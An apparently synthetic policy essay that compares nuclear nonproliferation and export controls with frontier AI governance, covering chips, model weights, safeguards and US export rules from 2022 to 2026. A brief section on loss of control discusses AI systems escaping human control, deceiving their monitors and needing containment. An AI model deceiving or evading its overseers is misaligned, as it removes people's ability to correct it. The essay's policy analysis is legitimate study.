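# Nonproliferation Concepts Applied to Frontier AI, and Where They Do Not Fit

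## How nuclear nonproliferation and export controls work, and what a frontier AI model is

Nuclear nonproliferation is the policy of keeping nuclear weapons away from states and groups that do not yet have them. Its main instruments are a treaty, an international inspection agency called the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and agreements among the countries that export nuclear equipment. Analysts have drawn on all three for ideas about governing artificial intelligence (AI). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Several propose that governments control advanced computer chips much as they now control bomb material. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, recalls in the magazine *Asterisk* that the founders of OpenAI said the most advanced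 AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA.

How far the borrowing can go depends on how the nuclear controls work and on what an AI model physically is.

### Why bomb material is the hard step

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which splits when slow neutrons strike it and can sustain a chain reaction. The two important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is very hard to separate from uranium-235 because the two have nearly the same chemical and physical properties. This separation is called enrichment. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 percent or more.

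Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it reaches the level used in reactor fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If none of those are lost, an enrichment plant must remove about 825 of the other 993 atoms to reach 4 percent uranium-235, and only about 167 more to reach 90 percent. This is why CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* describes the step from reactor fuel to bomb fuel as the quicker and easier one.

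Plutonium barely exists in nature. A state makes it by irradiating uranium in a reactor, then separating it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. The chemistry is simpler than enrichment, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavily shielded plants and remote handling.

The budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, indicates how hard it was to produce fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending through 1945 at $1.89 billion, including $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge, where the enrichment plants stood, and $390 million for Hanford, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million. Wellerstein (2013) concludes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent of the money went to plants for fissile material and 4 percent to Los Alamos.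 Physicists in many countries already understood chain reactions and the basic idea of enrichment. In Wellerstein's view, Germany's lack of an industrial program mattered more than any gap in its physics.

### The treaty and the suppliers

Nuclear control therefore concentrates on the material and the plants that make it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. These five agree not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. All other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards from the IAEA, whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, they keep the right to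 civilian nuclear energy, and every party promises to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

The export side of the system comes from Article III.2 of the treaty. Members may not supply fissile material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. A history reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026) traces the first exporters' group, the Zangger Committee, to this clause. Starting in 1971, the committee worked out which equipment the clause covered and drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a demand for safeguards. The list left out technical know-how, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty.

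India exposed the weakness in May 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold it, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which such reactors use to slow neutrons. In records included in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), Kissinger, then US secretary of state, tells Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well. In 1975 seven suppliers began meeting in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. French diplomats had worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves", and France joined only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus.

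This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). It took over the trigger list, added technologies to it, and called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, its members also agreed to apply their conditions to all states. The group was then largely inactive for over a decade. According to its own history, circulated in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019), it revived after the discovery in the early 1990s that an NPT member had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build listed equipment. The member was Iraq. In response, the NSG added a second list in 1992, for dual-use items, and made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear activities a condition of supply. In 2004 it added a "catch-all" rule for unlisted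 goods that may be meant for a weapons program.

### A cartel over a physical input

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that nuclear weapons spread because sellers compete. When many countries sell nuclear plants, a buyer can play them off against each other until one offers a lower price, a more capable plant or looser conditions on its use. Great powers can stop this by binding the sellers to common rules, which matter most for enrichment and reprocessing. Sellers can still offer reactors, because a country that can neither enrich nor reprocess cannot turn a reactor or its fuel into a weapon.

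Gheorghe tests the theory against a record of nuclear plant sales from 1945 to 2014. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the market was largely open. Two more did between 1975 and 1990, after the NSG began work. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave them up.

The NSG rejects part of this description. In an account circulated by the IAEA, it says it has no mechanism for limiting supply and leaves licensing decisions to each government. It also says that its guidelines are not legally binding and that few NPT members have ever been refused an export. These claims are compatible with a cartel that fixes terms of sale rather than quantities. Members also notify each other when they refuse a dual-use sale and agree not to approve a similar one without first consulting the government that refused, so a buyer cannot simply turn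 to another member.

It is harder to tell how much of the result the cartel explains, because ten nuclear-armed states are a small sample and several other things changed at about the same time. The scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF published a review of Gheorghe's article that suggests the shock of India's test was enough to produce the tighter controls, whatever the relations between the superpowers. That dispute is about why the cartel formed, but Robichaud raises a larger doubt about its importance. In his reading, only nine countries have the bomb today because nearly all the others weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against it, influenced by alliances, the threat of sanctions and a growing norm against acquiring it. Export controls encouraged that decision by making the bomb slower, more expensive and riskier to get, but they did not make getting it impossible, as Pakistan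 and North Korea showed.

### Export control beyond the nuclear field

Three other supplier groups apply the same method to other weapons. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, covers missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction and had 35 members in 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the broadest, covering conventional arms and dual-use goods in general, and is therefore the natural home for controls on electronics and software. It had 42 participants at the end of 2023, against 48 for the NSG, by the count in SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.)

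According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, Wassenaar grew out of COCOM, a Cold War body of 17 states through which the West kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Russia is now a member, and additions to Wassenaar's lists need consensus. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU responded by adopting the proposed controls on their own. China belongs to the NSG, but its applications to the other three regimes stalled over members' concerns about its exports, according to an earlier SIPRI analysis. Russia's veto and China's absence from three of the regimes both matter for AI, where China is the main target of American controls.

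Member governments, rather than the groups themselves, have the power to stop shipments under national law. *Multilateral Export Control and Non-Proliferation Regimes*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), explains that the United States writes the agreed controls into its own lists and regulations. Dual-use goods fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department runs. Four terms from these regulations recur in debates about AI.

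The regulations start with the item being exported, which may be a physical good, a piece of software, or "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The exporter looks for the item on a control list, where every entry has an export control classification number. Entry 3A225, for instance, covers frequency changers, which are power supplies that can drive the motors of enrichment centrifuges. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and a number in the 200s for nuclear nonproliferation. The entry covers only devices that run at 600 hertz or more and meet further limits on power and precision, so an exporter can check a device against it using a data sheet.

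The classification and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a license, which is government permission for a given transaction. Goods on no list may also need a license because of who is buying them or how they will be used. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law generally treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, called a deemed export, even though nothing has crossed a border. The regulations mostly do not cover information that a company has published for anyone to read.

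### What a frontier model consists of

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability existing at a given date, so the term refers to different systems each year. The model is a very long calculation whose results depend on billions or trillions of stored numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random weights and has the model predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a huge body of text. A program then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks.

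Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb for the main phase is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A specialized AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take nearly 2,900 years. Ten thousand such chips, wired together in a data center, would take a little over 100 days. This is the basis for comparing chips with fissile material. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that much of the analogy: both technologies need finite physical inputs, and by their figures the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. They also point out who does the building. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable models and governments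 two.

The finished model is a file. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and one or two servers can run it. Developers offer access in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and users send requests over the internet and get back only the output. The developer can refuse a request, keep records and close an account. With open release, anyone may download the weights and run or modify them, and the developer cannot recall them.

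As of December 2026, the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger models they have not released.

### Five assumptions behind nuclear control

The nuclear nonproliferation system relies on five conditions, none of which holds perfectly even for nuclear weapons: a scarce input, slow technical change, a designed and recognizable product, a civilian use separable from the military one, and a clear line between having the weapon and not having it.

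The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the lack of weapon-usable material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. A state that has used up its stock must return to the production plants for more.

A control list can stay useful when the technology it covers changes slowly. The NSG barely met between 1978 and 1991, yet its guidelines remained a working reference because a bomb still needed the same two materials, made by the same two routes. Enrichment technology improved and spread in those years, and Iraq found the gaps, but revising the list every decade or so was still defensible.

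Nuclear weapons are built deliberately, and much of the equipment for making fissile material has features that serve no other purpose. Export controls can therefore identify such equipment by a legal test of whether it was "especially designed or prepared". For less distinctive equipment, the NSG's dual-use list covers only items that are "significant" and "controllable".

Peaceful and military nuclear work are well separated at reactors, but poorly at the plants that make reactor fuel. A commercial enrichment plant can be reconfigured to make bomb material, and some power reactors burn fuel made with reprocessed plutonium. Klyman and Piliero therefore go too far when they see hard lines between the two kinds of work and describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose. The separation has held up in practice because a country can run reactors on imported fuel without owning a plant that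 makes it.

The treaty draws the sharpest line between states that have nuclear weapons and states that don't, because it permanently bases a state's legal status on whether it set off a nuclear explosion before a fixed date. Actual capabilities are harder to classify. Israel built a bomb in secret in 1967, and by Robichaud's count some two dozen countries keep part of the necessary capability as a hedge. Over time, a government can get just short of assembling a weapon without breaking any of its obligations.

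## The case for treating dangerous AI capability as something that proliferates

Leaders of AI companies did much to bring nuclear concepts into AI policy. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, recount that OpenAI's founders and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have held up the IAEA as a guide. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, concludes that the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed over dozens of other analogies for AI.

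The idea that dangerous AI capability proliferates is narrower than most of these comparisons, which concern the size of the danger or the pace of the race. On this view, an ability such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen starts with a few developers and spreads to many users, and governments should limit its spread as they limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the case at length. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The US government has since tried a version of the idea. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5, on June 12, 2026,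 and lifted the restriction on June 30.

### From dangerous abilities to restricted access

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, lays out the case for nonproliferation. AI is improving at coding and scientific research, which at some point could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. The world has enough terrorists and other malicious people that some would try. Existing defenses cannot reliably stop them, and one successful attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. Toner accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore prevent wide access to such models.

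The claim about small groups depends on what has kept mass-casualty weapons out of their hands so far. For nuclear weapons, the barrier is mainly obtaining material such as plutonium, which an AI model cannot supply. Expertise matters more for pathogens and cyberattacks, and a model can provide it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an attack like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, has so far taken the skills of a state or a small elite, and that AI could put such attacks within reach of individuals. They also report that some AI systems without bioweapons safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology tests. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* gives an older example, in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to find more than 40,000 potential toxins, some with a predicted toxicity above that of the nerve agent VX.

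A high test score or a predicted molecule is still several steps short of a weapon. In mid-2025 Horowitz and Kahn were uncertain whether these risks were real or hypothetical. They added that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. Official opinion has since moved toward concern. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by October 2026 the leading developers and the risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes treated a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as credible, though none had yet happened.

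Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, as evidence that someone would try to cause mass harm. One group's use of a chemical weapon is little evidence of how many others would attempt something worse. But the argument requires only a handful of such groups, because it assumes that a single success would be catastrophic.

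The case also depends on the state of defenses. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that any dual-use technology should be allowed to spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limited if it favors attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. They consider it debatable whether to limit technology that favors attackers but causes only local harm. They place both biology and critical infrastructure in the category where harm could be catastrophic. A pathogen can replicate while researchers are still developing a vaccine. The software that runs power grids and water plants can go unpatched for years because the plant cannot stop running or the supplier no longer exists.

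The release of Mythos in 2026 suggests that this premise is stronger for biology than for much of computing. The model was unusually good at hacking, and Anthropic first gave it only to selected organizations. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used it to find and fix flaws in their own software, and a few weeks' lead may have been enough for such defenders, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take far longer to put in place. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better than a power grid.

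Even if all these premises are true, they justify restricting access only if other remedies fall short and the drawbacks of restriction are tolerable. Anderljung and Hazell address both conditions. They divide misuse into stages in which a malicious person gains a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces consequences. Society can intervene at any stage, but earlier intervention tends to block more legitimate use. A rule against all text about violence, for instance, would also stop a novelist. They therefore prefer remedies at the later stages. They think the case for restricting the capability itself is strongest when the harm is especially severe, the later remedies are weak, and developers can target the restriction narrowly.

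These conditions must be judged separately for each capability, and someone can agree that a capability is dangerous but still reject nonproliferation as the response. Toner rejects it, arguing that a given capability soon becomes too cheap to withhold. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects to the burden of enforcement. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was workable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

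### Chips, weights and safeguards

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring rival powers by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Terrorists are less predictable, so the paper would limit their capabilities instead, through what it calls compute security, information security and AI security.

Compute security means treating advanced AI chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this by citing a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute that goes into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. Sellers of high-end chips would apply for a license that lists the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation. Inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras inside data centers to check that chips were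 at their recorded locations, and satellite images to find undeclared sites. Broken or obsolete chips would go through verified disposal so nobody could quietly resell them.

Unlike uranium, chips can also help enforce the rules. New firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) could let a chip estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from several known landmarks, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. The chip could also stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed its authorization, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

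Information security protects the model weights and the research ideas behind them. Companies would give access to the weights only to staff who need it and would watch for insiders who might leak them. Governments would help to vet employees, share intelligence about hackers and require companies to test their defenses with simulated break-ins. These measures are meant to stop a well-funded terrorist organization or an ideologically motivated employee, but not the best spies of a major power. Hendrycks and colleagues think security strong enough to stop those spies would take years and drive away talent, since by their estimate more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They worry more about publication than about theft by a rival state, because anyone, including terrorists, can obtain published weights. They therefore propose an international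 ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

AI security covers the safeguards around a model that the public can use. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt it when its internal activity relates to weapons. Some systems with these protections withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. Identity checks would let a working virologist use capabilities that anonymous users cannot. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. Nuclear plants need a license to operate, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing suits a field whose best practices can change every year. They would instead make developers presumptively liable for part of the damage if someone used their model to cause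 major harm.

These protections partly depend on one another. Filters and identity checks work while a model stays on its developer's servers, but anyone who obtains the weights can remove the safeguards. Only the chip controls would then remain, and they are weak against a small group because a finished model needs little hardware to run. Keeping a dangerous model from terrorists therefore depends mostly on information security, including the ban on open release.

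### Terrorists, rival states and loss of control

People use "nonproliferation" for at least three aims in AI policy: keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists, keeping a rival state behind, and preventing anyone from building a system that escapes human control. A tool that serves one of these aims may be useless for another.

The goal with terrorists, and with the small pariah states that Hendrycks and colleagues group with them, is to keep a fixed level of AI capability out of their hands for as long as it remains dangerous. The useful tools are controls on model weights, on users, and on outside services such as custom DNA synthesis. Chip export controls do little because, as Toner points out, they cannot stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. Rival powers also have to cooperate, because a terrorist can use a Chinese open-weight model as easily as an American one. Hendrycks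 and colleagues therefore treat China as a potential partner, citing the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure Russia's nuclear and chemical stocks after the Soviet collapse. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* also treats misuse by such groups as a matter for US-Chinese coordination.

In CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described his proposal for a bargain modeled on the NPT. Governments would control where advanced chips go, license the data centers that train models and monitor who trains the most capable ones. Countries that joined would get easier access to those models for science and other peaceful uses. Robichaud, interviewed for the same article, doubted that this access would attract them. States value the IAEA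 for its help with reactors and radiotherapy, but he thought the market might deliver AI's benefits without an agency.

Holding back a rival state is a different task, and even partial success is useful. In October 2022 the United States banned selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Even if some chips get through, a rival with fewer chips may train weaker models, or train them later. Toner finds export controls far more realistic for this purpose, because a frontier training cluster may contain hundreds of thousands of chips. But protecting the weights becomes much harder, because they must be secured against state-level spying, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider implausible to stop.

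The NPT is a poor precedent for this aim, and COCOM's Cold War embargo is a closer one. China already builds models not far behind the best American ones, so American controls are meant to preserve a lead rather than keep a newcomer out. Even that purpose is not fully settled. Toner told Wiblin in an interview that there had been "very little agreement" on what the export controls were for, and that shared hostility to China let people support them without deciding. The controls may also make cooperation against terrorists harder. In a 2025 RAND paper that Hatz summarizes, Boudreaux and colleagues trace the NPT to a moment when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping further spread. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean.

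Loss of control can begin with the most capable and best-guarded developer, so keeping dangerous capabilities from others does not prevent it. The NPT let five states keep their weapons, and an equivalent rule for AI would leave the leading companies free to build the systems that pose this risk. Preventing loss of control calls for limits on frontier development, ways to verify those limits, and containment during development. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes some containment under AI security, such as cutting a system off from outside networks and monitoring it for deception. But Hendrycks and colleagues also write that if people launched fully automated AI research at full speed, they would probably lose control even with the best existing safeguards. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the hazardous capabilities and no one could verify that others had stopped.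 Other security institutions now work on the same problem. At the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) ask *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, and CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* is about irreversible loss of control.

Advocates do not always make clear which of these dangers motivates them. Toner finds that many who publicly cite terrorism turn out, when pressed, to fear an AI takeover at least as much, and to expect such fast progress that restrictions would matter only for a short time. Listeners, however, hear a plan for permanent and intrusive control, which Toner thinks damages these advocates' credibility. Toner exempts Hendrycks and colleagues from this criticism because they explicitly seek to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

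### How much the nuclear analogy can support

Hatz's review shows how widely researchers have used nuclear history. Hatz found 43 English-language works that focus on AI risk or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear field and make recommendations. They fall into four problem areas: the early governance of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Proposals to control chips as governments control fissile material appear mainly in the work on security strategy and international agreements. The work on domestic regulation instead draws lessons from nuclear power plants on safety culture, liability and incident reporting.

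Hatz's central finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides a developed vocabulary for deterrence and stability, as well as warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in American dominance. It also makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss, because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of the bomb. This finding describes how authors use the analogy, and the way Hatz selected works favors it. Hatz excluded works that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so the sample consists largely of people who already thought nuclear history was worth studying.

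Critics object that the nuclear comparison is misleading. Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Kahn, of Georgetown University, argue that AI has far wider uses than nuclear technology, has no equivalent of fissile material that suppliers can withhold, and gives an advantage that grows gradually rather than all at once. They fear that the comparison makes people too hopeful about controlling the spread of models and takes effort away from standards bodies and existing regulators. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly argues that in cybersecurity, a focus on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

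Hatz and these critics disagree less than it seems. Hatz defends the analogy as an aid to thinking and accepts that copying a policy directly requires a much closer match between the two fields. Hendrycks and colleagues propose copying a policy when they ask governments to treat chips like enriched uranium. Their proposal therefore requires the closer match, which Hatz's defense of the analogy does not establish.

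## Advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny its product to a buyer. In the nuclear field, the plants that enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel are the chokepoint. Advanced chips are the proposed equivalent for AI, because only a handful of companies can make them. The United States has acted on this idea since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on how well it works.

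### From the lithography machine to the data center

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Other machines deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, discussed the equipment industry in 2026 on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said five companies make the vast majority of advanced equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

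The Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures other firms' designs, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing market for the finer generations of chip, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips and had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors, the main type used for AI. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. The leading makers of HBM are South Korean. The finished chips go into data centers, where AI developers run them or cloud companies rent them out.

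No single country has the whole chip supply chain, but the United States claims authority over most of it. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad falls under American export law if American technology went into making it. McGuire considers it impossible to remove American technology from advanced chipmaking. In 2020, the first Trump administration used the rule to cut Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, off from TSMC, and the Biden administration later extended the method to China as a whole. The United States can bind foreign chip sellers by itself, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group needed its members' consensus for each new rule. It still needs help from the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to enforce its rules on chips.

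### Chips and fissile material compared

Sastry and colleagues compare the steps of processing uranium with those of developing AI. Uranium ore becomes yellowcake, which becomes reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how far a plant enriches it. In AI, raw materials become chips, which developers use to produce a more or less capable model. Both processes are slow and expensive, and governments could monitor them.

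The parallel is inexact, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips process data, so they resemble the centrifuges that process uranium more than the uranium itself, and a data center resembles an enrichment plant. This affects what a control can achieve, because a second bomb takes more uranium, while a trained model contains no chips and its developer can use the same ones to train the next model.

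| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Radioactive, though shielding can hide enriched uranium | Nothing distinctive to detect in a shipment, but large data centers are visible from space |
| Quantifiability | Kilograms, and percentage of uranium-235 | Number of chips, and operations per second |
| Substitutability | None: a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239 | Partial: weaker chips in larger numbers, rented chips, better algorithms |
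| Lifespan | Half-life of about 700 million years for uranium-235 and 24,000 for plutonium-239 | A few years before newer chips far outperform them |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the NSG's list | One maker of EUV machines, one dominant manufacturer, one dominant designer |

Advanced chips have fewer suppliers than enriched uranium, which makes them easier to control, a comparison that Sastry and colleagues make themselves. Chips are also as easy to count as uranium is to weigh. How easily they can be detected depends on scale. Customs officers have no instrument that picks out a smuggled chip, and inspectors cannot trace chips to their source the way they trace nuclear material, by its radiation and chemistry. But a site with a hundred thousand chips needs so much power and cooling that analysts can find it in satellite images.

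Chips become outdated quickly, which makes them easier to control in one respect. Bomb material that a state acquires today will still be usable in a century, so a single failure of control is permanent, whereas smuggled chips lose value as new generations appear. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, was two generations old by 2026, and the company's B200 and B300 chips each do about 2.5 times as much work as an H100. But a government that wants to hold a rival back must also deny it each new generation.

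The comparison is weakest on whether quantity can make up for quality. Reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent cannot make a bomb in any quantity without further enrichment, but enough mediocre chips can do the work of a smaller number of good ones. Huawei already links 384 of its processors into one high-speed system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This approach uses more power and loses more time moving data between chips.

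### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rules required a license to sell China chips above certain performance levels, and the government would deny applications by default. McGuire recalls that officials expected AI models to keep improving as developers used more compute. Some were certain of this, while McGuire thought it a strong possibility and believed the policy would be worthwhile either way. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just under the limits. After the government tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia produced another, the H20.

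In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip export licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. By default, the government would refuse licenses for China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. Most other countries, including India, Israel and Switzerland, were in a middle tier, each capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap, and companies that met security conditions could buy more. The rule also controlled exports of some model weights.

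The tiers resembled the NPT's division of states into groups with different rights, but the United States alone assigned them and offered no bargain like the treaty's. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the international law firm Morrison Foerster, companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

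The administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of this class. A chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" is below 21,000. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. The H100 and H200 are both rated at about 15,800. The conditions include outside testing, a ban on military use and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Speaking later in 2026, McGuire thought that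 the government had approved some sales but that no H200s had yet arrived.

Meanwhile, the department was drafting a worldwide rule with tiers based on the size of the purchase rather than the country. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the draft from press reports. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had the lightest review. Larger buyers would have needed US government approval before applying for a license, and would have had to disclose who was renting their computing power. Purchases of more than 200,000 chips would have required security assurances from the buyer's government and investment in American AI by the buyer. Tiers based on quantity suit chips better than tiers based on nationality, since the number of chips largely determines what a buyer can train. But the investment condition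 had no obvious security purpose. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, feared that the government would use the licenses as leverage in negotiations with allies, and the Fudan paper reaches a similar conclusion. The government withdrew the draft on March 13, 2026. Three days later it began a program to promote exports of complete American AI systems.

The next rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China. Megaspeed had bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). US officials also suspect it of smuggling. In November 2026, Nvidia opened an investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves to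 close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the new rule the first policy response to the scandal.

Renting chips abroad had been legal. McGuire said in 2026 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, could train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud without breaking any law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a new rule meant to prevent buyers from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than the bureau.

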